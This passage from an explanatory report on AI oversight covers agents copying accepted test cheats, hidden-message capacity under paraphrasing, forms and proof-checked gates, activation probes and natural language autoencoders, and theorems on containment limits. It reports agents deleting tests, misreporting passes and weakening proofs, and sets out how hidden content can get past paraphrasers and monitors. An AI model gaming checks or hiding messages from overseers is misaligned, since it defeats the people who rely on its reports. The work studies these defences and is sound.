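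The effect partly persisted after the task ended. On a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was still empty, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore remove much of the effect, even if some notes carry over.

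Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

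Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading.

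## Rewriting messages and checking them by machine

The agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected, because they still received the original code. Instead of delivering the original, a gate can restate a message in new words, reduce it to entries on a form, or pass on a result only after a small program has checked a proof of it.

### Paraphrasing

A paraphraser is a trusted model that restates each message before it reaches the receiver. The coding agent's 20-sentence report could carry 40 hidden bits because each sentence had four equivalent wordings, enough to encode two bits. The paraphraser works out what each sentence means and picks one of the four wordings at random, so anyone who studies the wording learns only the paraphraser's random choices.

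In symbols, let S be the secret, M the meaning of the report and W′ the wording that leaves the gate. If the choice of W′ depends on nothing but M and chance, then

I(S; W′ | M) = 0

so the wording reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the meaning already reveals.

In practice some of the original wording may get through. Suppose each sentence has only two wordings, and the paraphraser keeps the agent's choice 70% of the time instead of 50%. Each sentence can then still carry

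1 − H(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits

where H(0.3), about 0.88 bits, is the uncertainty about whether the paraphraser changed the wording. The report's capacity falls from 20 bits to about 2.4, but 108 such reports could still carry a 256-bit encryption key. Lampson made the same point about noisy signals in 1973.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made the best-known measurement of this defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They built several methods of hiding random bits in a model's answers, had a second model paraphrase the answers, and measured how much of the hidden message was still recoverable. In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. They chose a weaker model as the paraphraser because a model that cannot read hidden content cannot deliberately preserve it.

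Paraphrasing reduced hidden information to at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text, but only when the paraphraser saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, and a separate check penalised answers that looked abnormal. At that rate, sending an encryption key would take about 85 kilobytes of text, or some 14,000 words. A single report could therefore carry little hidden information, but a large team of agents could still send a lot. Anthropic's 45 agents produced 27 million tokens, which could carry about 324,000 bits at four bytes per token.

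Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions but reduced it by 8% on open-ended requests. It added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 and about 50% to the waiting time.

### What a paraphraser has to keep

A paraphraser preserves meaning, so it also preserves any information the sender encodes in its choice of what to say. Suppose the coding agent has ten true reasons for a change and gives three of them. It can choose the three in 120 ways, so its choice can carry 6.9 bits, which survive a faithful paraphrase because it keeps all three reasons.

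The 2023 figure is therefore not a general upper limit. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages encoded in the choice of ideas survive ordinary paraphrasing better than messages encoded in wording. Paraphrasing that targeted the feature carrying the message reduced the share of messages recovered intact by 58 to 72 percentage points, but a defender would first have to identify that feature. Removing the chain of thought would close the channel, although doing so lowered the accuracy of the three models tested by 20 to 33 points on one set of questions and 28 to 43 on another.

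Numbers present a similar problem. The paraphrasing instructions in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tell the model to replace every surface feature of a text, including punctuation, but a figure such as "roughly 37%" has to keep its value and its degree of uncertainty. A whole-number percentage can carry up to 6.7 bits, and the paraphraser can't change it without making the message false.

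Roger and Greenblatt describe cases in which a paraphraser might notice a suspicious choice but be unable to replace it. For example, an encryption program may need a large prime number, and a weak model may not be able to generate a different one. In code, swapping two function calls may be harmless or may break the program, and telling which can require a deep understanding of the code. They suggest penalising unusual choices in the original text, so that the sender has to use textbook examples, primes from a common library and a strict coding style.

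Paraphrasing also doesn't correct false statements. If the agent reports that all tests pass when it has deleted one, a good paraphrase will repeat the lie. And because the paraphraser chooses the wording, a misaligned paraphraser could hide its own messages in it.

Developers could also paraphrase a model's reasoning during training. Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that this might keep the reasoning readable. If the model drifted into language the paraphraser didn't understand, the rewriting would damage its reasoning and it would earn less reward. However, the model might learn to get hidden content past that particular paraphraser. If training without a paraphraser produces hidden reasoning, Schulz suggests training with one and then using a very different one once the model is deployed.

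### Separating the reasoner from the speaker

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has proposed splitting the work between two models, with a paraphraser between them. The first model, which he called the Shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction and later renamed the Mind, works on the problem and writes a long chain of thought. The paraphraser rewords it, and the second model, the Face, reads the reworded version and writes the reply to the user.

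The split is meant to keep training pressure on the reply from affecting the reasoning, which can happen when the same weights produce both. If users give low ratings to reports that admit to deleting a test, training on those ratings changes only the Face's weights. The Mind can still write about the deletion in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. The paraphraser makes it harder for the two models to develop a private code.

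This works only if developers keep users' approval out of the Mind's reward. If both models share one reward, the Mind may learn to write whatever reasoning leads the Face to a reply users approve of.

The two models also share no activations, so everything the Face learns from the Mind passes through readable text. But the design doesn't force the Mind to write down how it reached its conclusions. A model as capable without written reasoning as GPT-6 Astra could give the Face a short argument that leaves out the important steps.

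Cost may be less of an obstacle than it first seemed, because developers that hide the raw chain of thought from users often already pay for a second model to summarize it. Paraphrasing the reasoning before the Mind has finished could be more disruptive. In one exploratory experiment, asking a model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 7%, even without any paraphrasing.

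### Forms, menus and typed fields

Where a message has a predictable purpose, a form can replace the paraphraser. The agent fills in the form, and a simple program reads each entry, checks that it is permitted and writes a fresh copy. Spacing, capital letters and the order of the entries don't survive, so the only thing the agent controls is the values. The company might give its coding agent this form:

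| Field | Permitted entries | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Fixed, not fixed, could not reproduce, needs a person | 2 bits |
| Tests run | All, some | 1 bit |
| File changed | One of 1,024 | 10 bits |
| First line changed | A whole number from 1 to 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Comment | 200 characters of free text | About 123 bits in ordinary prose; 1,314 if the gate accepts any keyboard character |

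The form can carry 25 bits without the comment and about six times as many with it, even if the comment reads like normal writing. The estimate for ordinary prose comes from Roger and Greenblatt's measurements of a small Llama 2 model, whose answers averaged 1,274 characters and contained about 783 bits of unpredictability, or 0.61 bits per character. Some of those bits are differences in meaning that the engineer would want to know about. The higher figure is for a comment that can be any string of the 95 characters on an English keyboard, including unreadable strings.

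A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a whole number, but it can still carry more information than the receiver needs. A field for the agent's confidence could carry up to 64 bits if it accepts any 64-bit number, 6.7 bits if it accepts only whole percentages, and 2.3 bits if it offers a menu of five levels. Designers can therefore reduce the capacity by allowing only as much precision as the receiver will use.

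Forms also protect other agents. In Vaid's experiments, a record that listed only each submission's score would not have shown teammates how the cheat worked, but it would also have hidden the useful parts of honest submissions.

A form, like a low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the agent can express but doesn't ensure that the entries are true. It also can't carry the repair itself, which may be thousands of bits of code. To let the repair through, the company needs a gate that can test whether a long, unfamiliar message does what it is supposed to do.

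### Results that carry their own proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A person might have to try dozens of divisions to find the two factors of 8,633, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97, regardless of who found them or why.

Proof-carrying code applies this idea to programs. The sender supplies a program with a formal proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the receiver runs the program only if a small checker accepts the proof. *Keel* (2026) uses this approach for small programs that run inside the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The kernel's usual analysis rejects some safe programs, which a proof would allow the kernel to accept. In the original form of proof-carrying code, the receiver must trust the checker and the rules of its logic, but not the program's author. Proof size can be a practical obstacle, and developers ended an earlier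 project of this kind after its proofs turned out to be very large.

The method suits language models well because a false proof does no harm if the checker rejects it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since the checker will make it try again. Suppose the company writes down the rule that the amount charged for any basket must equal the prices plus tax, rounded once to the nearest cent. The coding agent then has to send a proof that its repair follows the rule, and the gate admits the repair only if the proof passes.

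Much of this work uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. A small part of Lean, its kernel, checks every step of a finished proof. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes several independent versions of the kernel, written in different programming languages. If two versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows that a machine can check a proof too long for people to read. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete proof in Lean that Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line per second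 for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it, but a mathematician needs to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses to know what Claude proved.

A proof of 13 million lines can hide a vast amount of content, but a gate can delete it after checking it and report only that the theorem holds, which takes one bit. If people read the proof to learn from it, the channel becomes wide again. For the shop's repair, the gate can delete the proof but has to keep the code, which can also carry hidden content.

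### Proofs for working software

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied machine-checked proofs to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into formal statements about 239 entry points, the places where a test starts running a library's code. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checked them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed bugs it found.

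Each proof shows that the test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the computer, with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. The proof doesn't show that a library gives correct answers. An image library that turned every photograph black could pass, unless one of the test's assertions ruled that out.

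*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project published in November, proved more ambitious properties. It showed that the main implementation of the Signal messaging protocol keeps its security guarantees, working from the unmodified machine code. People guided one AI agent in writing the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. Other agents then wrote the proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that reviewers still have to trust.

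### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check shows that a theorem follows from particular definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that it doesn't show whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what people want. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for expert help, but their examples are concrete.

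A badly stated theorem can make a false claim provable. In one example, researchers gave a translation model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated the claim into Lean but added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

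The coding agent could get a worthless proof accepted in the same way if its theorem covered only baskets with fewer than zero items. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. The company can reduce this risk by approving the theorem before the agent starts. It can also check that at least one real basket meets the theorem's assumptions and that the original, faulty code does not satisfy the theorem.

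A theorem can be correctly proved about a formal model that doesn't match the real system. When researchers asked Claude for a model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Working directly from compiled code, as the Signal and 123-library projects did, avoids this error, although someone still has to describe the processor correctly.

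A proof also doesn't protect against a failure that nobody specified. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By itself, this theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that left the data unchanged.

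In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude search lean-zip for faults with more than 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two other faults. The first was that a 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes would crash the program. The proofs missed this because no theorems covered the part that opens archives. The second was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses and that the proofs assume works.

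These faults were accidents, but a misaligned agent could use the same gap. The agent's repair might satisfy the rounding theorem and also send every customer's address to an outside server. The company could add a theorem that the code contacts no outside server, but it would have to think of that risk first.

Finally, the checker does not verify the text around the proof, such as comments, the theorem's name and the agent's covering message. If the agent sends a valid proof about rounding with the message "This proves the release is safe", the proof does not make that claim more reliable, but the engineer may be more inclined to believe it. A stricter gate would show the engineer only the approved theorem and the checker's verdict.

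### Gatekeepers for actions in the world

Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends proof checking from programs to the effects of an AI system on its surroundings. This approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how those surroundings behave, and a safety specification, which states what must remain true. A verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. In a gatekeeper based on this design, an AI system proposes an action with evidence that the action is safe, and the action takes effect only if the verifier accepts the evidence.

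Suppose a model controls the valve of a water tank that holds 1,000 litres and now contains 700. According to the world model, water flows in at 18 to 22 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. The verifier uses the highest flow, so opening the valve for t minutes is acceptable only if

700 + 22t ≤ 1,000

The verifier would allow the model to open the valve for 13 minutes, which could bring the tank to 986 litres, and block 14 minutes, which could bring it to 1,008. The model's reason for opening the valve doesn't affect the decision. But if rain can also get into the tank and the world model leaves it out, 20 litres of rain could make the tank overflow after the verifier has approved the 13 minutes.

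Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can leave things out, as long as it covers all the effects that matter to the specification and overestimates the danger where it can't be exact. Engineers can build such a model for a tank, but nobody can build one for the effect of a paragraph on its reader. A gatekeeper of this kind is therefore much better suited to controlling machines than to checking advice.

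The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes £59 million of backing and a plan for a common platform that would hold world models and specifications and check proof certificates. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to demonstrate economic benefits from advanced AI in fields including safety-critical ones.

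The programme had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities that this way of working needs, but it has since stopped the selection and put more effort into the common platform instead. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leaders now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without its help, and that they would probably have rejected every applicant.

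Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is moving towards practical applications. ARIA expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can describe a system far more exactly than a hospital or an economy. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include the code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

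## Reading a model's internal activations

Paraphrasers and proof checkers work only on what a model sends, but a monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. The model doesn't produce these numbers for a reader, and developers don't normally reward it based on them. Activations therefore provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, which matters more as models write out less of their reasoning.

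Activations are unlabelled, so a monitor needs a tool to interpret them. A probe scores them on one question that engineers choose in advance, while an activation-to-text reader describes them in words.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a company wants to know when its coding agent is about to delete a test. Engineers could build a linear probe in four steps:

1. They collect labelled examples: recorded sessions in which the agent went on to delete a test, and similar sessions in which it did not.
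2. They run the model on each example and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the network.
3. A program searches for a direction in activation space, which is a list of coefficients, one for each number in the activation. It adjusts them until the deletion examples score high and the others score low.
4. They choose a threshold. In use, the probe raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

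For an activation h, a direction w and a constant b, the score is

w · h + b

If activations had only two numbers, the program might find w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An activation of (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and one of (1, 2) would score 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. With a threshold of 2, only the first would raise an alarm.

A basic probe takes little computing power to build. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes one that detects toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Training it on 2,000 labelled comments took about four minutes on a laptop. Depending on the layer, the probe scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one 82% to 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85), where guessing would give 50%.

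A probe's accuracy can also be misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained a classifier on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, using activations of up to 4,096 numbers. With so few examples and so many numbers per example, some direction will separate almost any two groups, so perfect accuracy on those examples means little. As a control, the study also trained classifiers on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If these do equally well, the first result isn't evidence that the model represents political sensitivity in a special way.

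### Probes in production

By 2026, developers were using probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job, because Gemini has already computed the activations.

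The simplest probe, which averages its score over every token, missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of very long ones. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a harmful request of a hundred tokens barely changes the average. A more elaborate probe averages its score over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and gave false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but it missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

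Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain 8% went to the language model. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers chose the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

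Anthropic built a similar system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to bypass the system, testers found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies now use systems that begin with a probe.

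Probes can also monitor an agent as it works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the company Reflection AI that updates its score at every token. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with each limited to flagging at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%. The comparison may favour the probe, because it was trained on more than a million passages labelled in much the same way as the test.

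### From misuse to misalignment

These systems are designed to detect help with cyberattacks or weapons, which an expert can usually recognise in the text. To build a probe for misaligned aims, engineers would need examples of a model that has such aims and of one that doesn't, but nobody can verify whether a model has them.

Researchers can test whether activations reveal misbehaviour by deliberately training a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes models trained to behave well when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but to misbehave on certain coding questions when it gives 2024. A probe could detect from the activations when the model was about to misbehave. But the researchers knew about this flaw because they had trained it into the model, and a flaw that arises by accident may be represented differently inside the network.

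Probes for lying have the same problem. Denamganaï reviews work in which probes separated honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUC of at least 0.96. But those probes also reacted to texts that were merely about deception, and the lies were already visible in the transcript. Later studies found that giving a text monitor a probe's scores helped it only slightly. In a comparison across seven kinds of lie, every detector did worst when the transcript alone could not reveal the lie, which is when a probe would be most useful.

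### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the properties its engineers chose to look for. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't require choosing properties in advance, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA consists of two networks, both trained from copies of the model being studied. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of it in English. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

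The verbaliser is first trained on another model's summaries of ordinary text, which teach it to produce readable English. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild more accurately. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that early in training, the descriptions offer little insight and the rebuilt activations are far from the originals, but both improve as training continues.

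The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A reconstructor scores 0 if it ignores the description and always returns the mean activation, and 1 if it rebuilds the activations perfectly. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction error is 30% of the error from always returning the mean.

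A description can score highly and still mislead a person who reads it literally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares lists of numbers, not claims. The two networks could even swap the meanings of two words without lowering the score, which is the failure of fidelity discussed earlier. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA on implausible descriptions. It ended with a score of 0.68, close to the standard version's 0.70, but an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version, which is also low.

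### What the original tests found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for a private code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations were only slightly less accurate, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on ordinary meaning. They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

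The method also helped engineers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led engineers to training examples with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. Nobody would probably have thought to build a probe for this in advance.

Another use is to detect when a model represents its situation as a test without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers read descriptions of the model's activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and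 under 1% on ordinary conversations. The measure rose when researchers strengthened the model's representation of being tested and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Reading more tokens would raise these rates, so they are not probabilities that the model believes it is in a test.

In a harder test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do whatever it expected a scoring model to rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. But the output of an NLA that read a later layer did not mention the scoring model, so success depended on choosing the right layer.

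The descriptions also contained many false claims, and training did not make these much rarer. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several tokens. These patterns were found in claims about the text, which people can check. Nobody has established whether they also hold for claims about what the model is planning.

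### The October 2026 analysis

Denamganaï approaches the problem through emergent communication, a field that studies how agents trained together develop their own ways of signalling. Researchers often use referential games, in which a speaker sees something and sends a message about it to a listener. The listener then has to either rebuild what the speaker saw (a generative game) or pick it out from several candidates (a discriminative game).

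Oversight is a discriminative task, in which an engineer reading a description wants to know which of several accounts of the model is true, such as whether the agent misunderstood a test or deleted it to get a better score. An NLA is instead trained on a generative game, in which the verbaliser never sees the alternative accounts and isn't rewarded for ruling out the wrong one. Denamganaï therefore predicted that descriptions would help a reader tell which activation they came from, but not which detailed claims about that activation were true.

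The analysis also sets a limit on what a description can add for someone who has the transcript. Let T be the transcript up to the token where the NLA reads the activation, h the activation and Z the description. Let Y be any fact that the transcript settles, such as whether the engineer mentioned customer data. Then

I(Y; Z | T) = 0

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

The first line means that a reader who has the transcript learns nothing more about Y from the description, because the transcript already determines Y. The second line holds because the model produces the activation from the transcript, and the verbaliser produces the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any, assuming that the model's weights do not depend on the conversation. A description may still save the reader time.

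The limit doesn't apply to facts about the model's own processing, such as why it deleted a test. These facts depend on the weights as well as the transcript, so an activation may reveal something the text does not. Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could work out the activations from the transcript, but a real monitor cannot. An NLA should therefore be most useful for the claims that are hardest to check.

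### Testing the prediction

Denamganaï tested NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on 96 and 93 conversations. In the ranking test described earlier, one false account turned a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. With Qwen's descriptions, the AI reader ranked the true account above 61.5% of its rivals. With descriptions of the wrong conversation it managed 56.3%, because the accounts themselves gave something away. The description had therefore closed only

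(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

of the gap to a perfect ranking. When the rivals were accounts of other conversations, the same reader ranked the right one above 86% of them. The descriptions conveyed what a conversation was about but very little of its detail, as Denamganaï had predicted.

A further experiment tested whether monitors could tell if a hint had changed a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, sometimes after a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If a model answered B without the hint and D with it, the hint had changed its answer. In other cases, the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The transcripts with the hint look the same in both cases. They can be distinguished only by checking the model's answer without the hint, which no monitor saw.

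| Model | Linear probe's AUC on two sets of questions | Descriptions that mentioned a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 and 0.72 | 0 of 465 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 and 0.76 | 0 of 630 |

The activations therefore contained information about whether the hint had mattered, but the descriptions did not convey it. Monitors that read the descriptions never closed more than 8% of the gap to a perfect ranking. Two other ways of turning activations into text did no better: the logit lens, which lists the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

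These results come from small models, with one NLA per model, and from a single token in each conversation. Denamganaï also asked the activation oracle only to describe the text in general, although the oracle was built to answer specific questions. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of what it had to detect.

### A backstop or a safety argument

AISI's May 2026 report calls methods that read a model's internals "a promising backstop". The best evidence for this view is that probes already work at scale and that NLAs have helped engineers find real faults. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* argues that NLAs are now useful enough to include in pre-release checks, as a source of hypotheses that people then confirm in other ways.

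The technique is also improving. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single rebuilt activation with a range of activations that would fit the description, which slowed the growth of false claims during training in three model families. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) let an NLA use several layers and tokens at once, which improved its results on tests that included spotting when a hint had misled a model.

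In the same AISI report, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use, or to make up for the loss of other kinds of oversight. False claims and the failure to mention hints support this conclusion. So does Bazzani and Mossing's finding that every test score improved early in training but some later fell, which means a developer can't assume that training an NLA for longer makes it a better auditor.

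The two views conflict less than they seem to, because investigations and safety arguments use the evidence differently. An investigator who reads that a model is thinking about Russian can check the training data, and a false lead wastes only time. A safety argument has to rely on the cases where the monitor finds nothing. The missing hints are a serious problem for that use, because 1,095 descriptions omitted hints that had often changed the answer. For now, the evidence supports using NLAs to start investigations but not to rule out misalignment.

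### What a gate would need

Before a gate could rely on activations, developers would have to show that the activation monitor catches misbehaviour that the transcript does not reveal. A fair test would compare it with a monitor that reads only the text, on cases where researchers know the truth independently, as they did with the hints. Nobody yet has an equally good way to establish what a model plans or intends. Researchers could try to give a model a particular aim, but they would have to confirm that the model had acquired it.

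If the gate uses descriptions, someone has to check each claim separately, because a description can be right about the subject and wrong about the detail that matters. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) does this for 1,517 claims from one NLA. The gate also needs a single threshold that works for every conversation. Denamganaï measured only how well monitors ranked accounts within each conversation, so the results do not show whether such a threshold exists.

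The monitor must also cover enough of the computation. An NLA reads one activation at a time, but a model can draw on activations from many earlier tokens when it writes the next token. Reading all of them would be too slow, because at about 500 tokens per description, a 1,000-token action would require about 500,000 tokens. A gate would therefore probably have to run probes on everything and NLAs only on what the probes flag. It would then never use the NLA to check for an aim that no probe was trained to detect.

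Finally, the results have to hold after further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. The results are less likely to hold if developers train the model to lower its probe scores, because the activations may change while the behaviour stays the same. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) explores this kind of training for harmfulness and dishonesty, with either one probe or several at the same layer. A developer who trains this way would need to test the behaviour itself, using evidence that was not used in the training.

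## What theory proves about the limits of filters and monitors

A mathematical proof can cover every possible monitor of a certain kind, including those nobody has built yet, whereas an experiment tests only particular monitors on particular models. Such proofs set limits on predicting from a program's code whether it will do harm, on detecting hidden content in ordinary-looking messages, and on filtering a powerful model's messages with a program that uses much less computation. These limits hold only under certain assumptions, so they don't apply to some gates.

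### Predicting harm from a program

Suppose the coding agent submits a program, and a gate has to decide from the code whether running it will do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no gate can decide this correctly for every program. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

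The argument is by contradiction. If a checker were always correct, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong.

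Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Take any program T and build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then performs an action known to be harmful.
2. If T stops, the new program does harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful action.
3. A checker that could always predict harm could therefore always tell whether T stops.
4. No program can do that, so no such checker exists.

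The result applies to a superintelligent system under two assumptions: the system can run any program, and it takes the state of the world as its input. Such a system counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its action would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Under these assumptions, no single algorithm can contain every such system.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers don't need to check every possible program. The response gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, whose behaviour anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The machine-checked proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries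 are consistent with the halting problem because each concerns a particular program.

CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is weaker for coding agents, whose most powerful tools let them run any code they write. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs would be useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, but their theorem doesn't establish this judgement about what people will want from AI.

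### Refusing whatever the gate cannot verify

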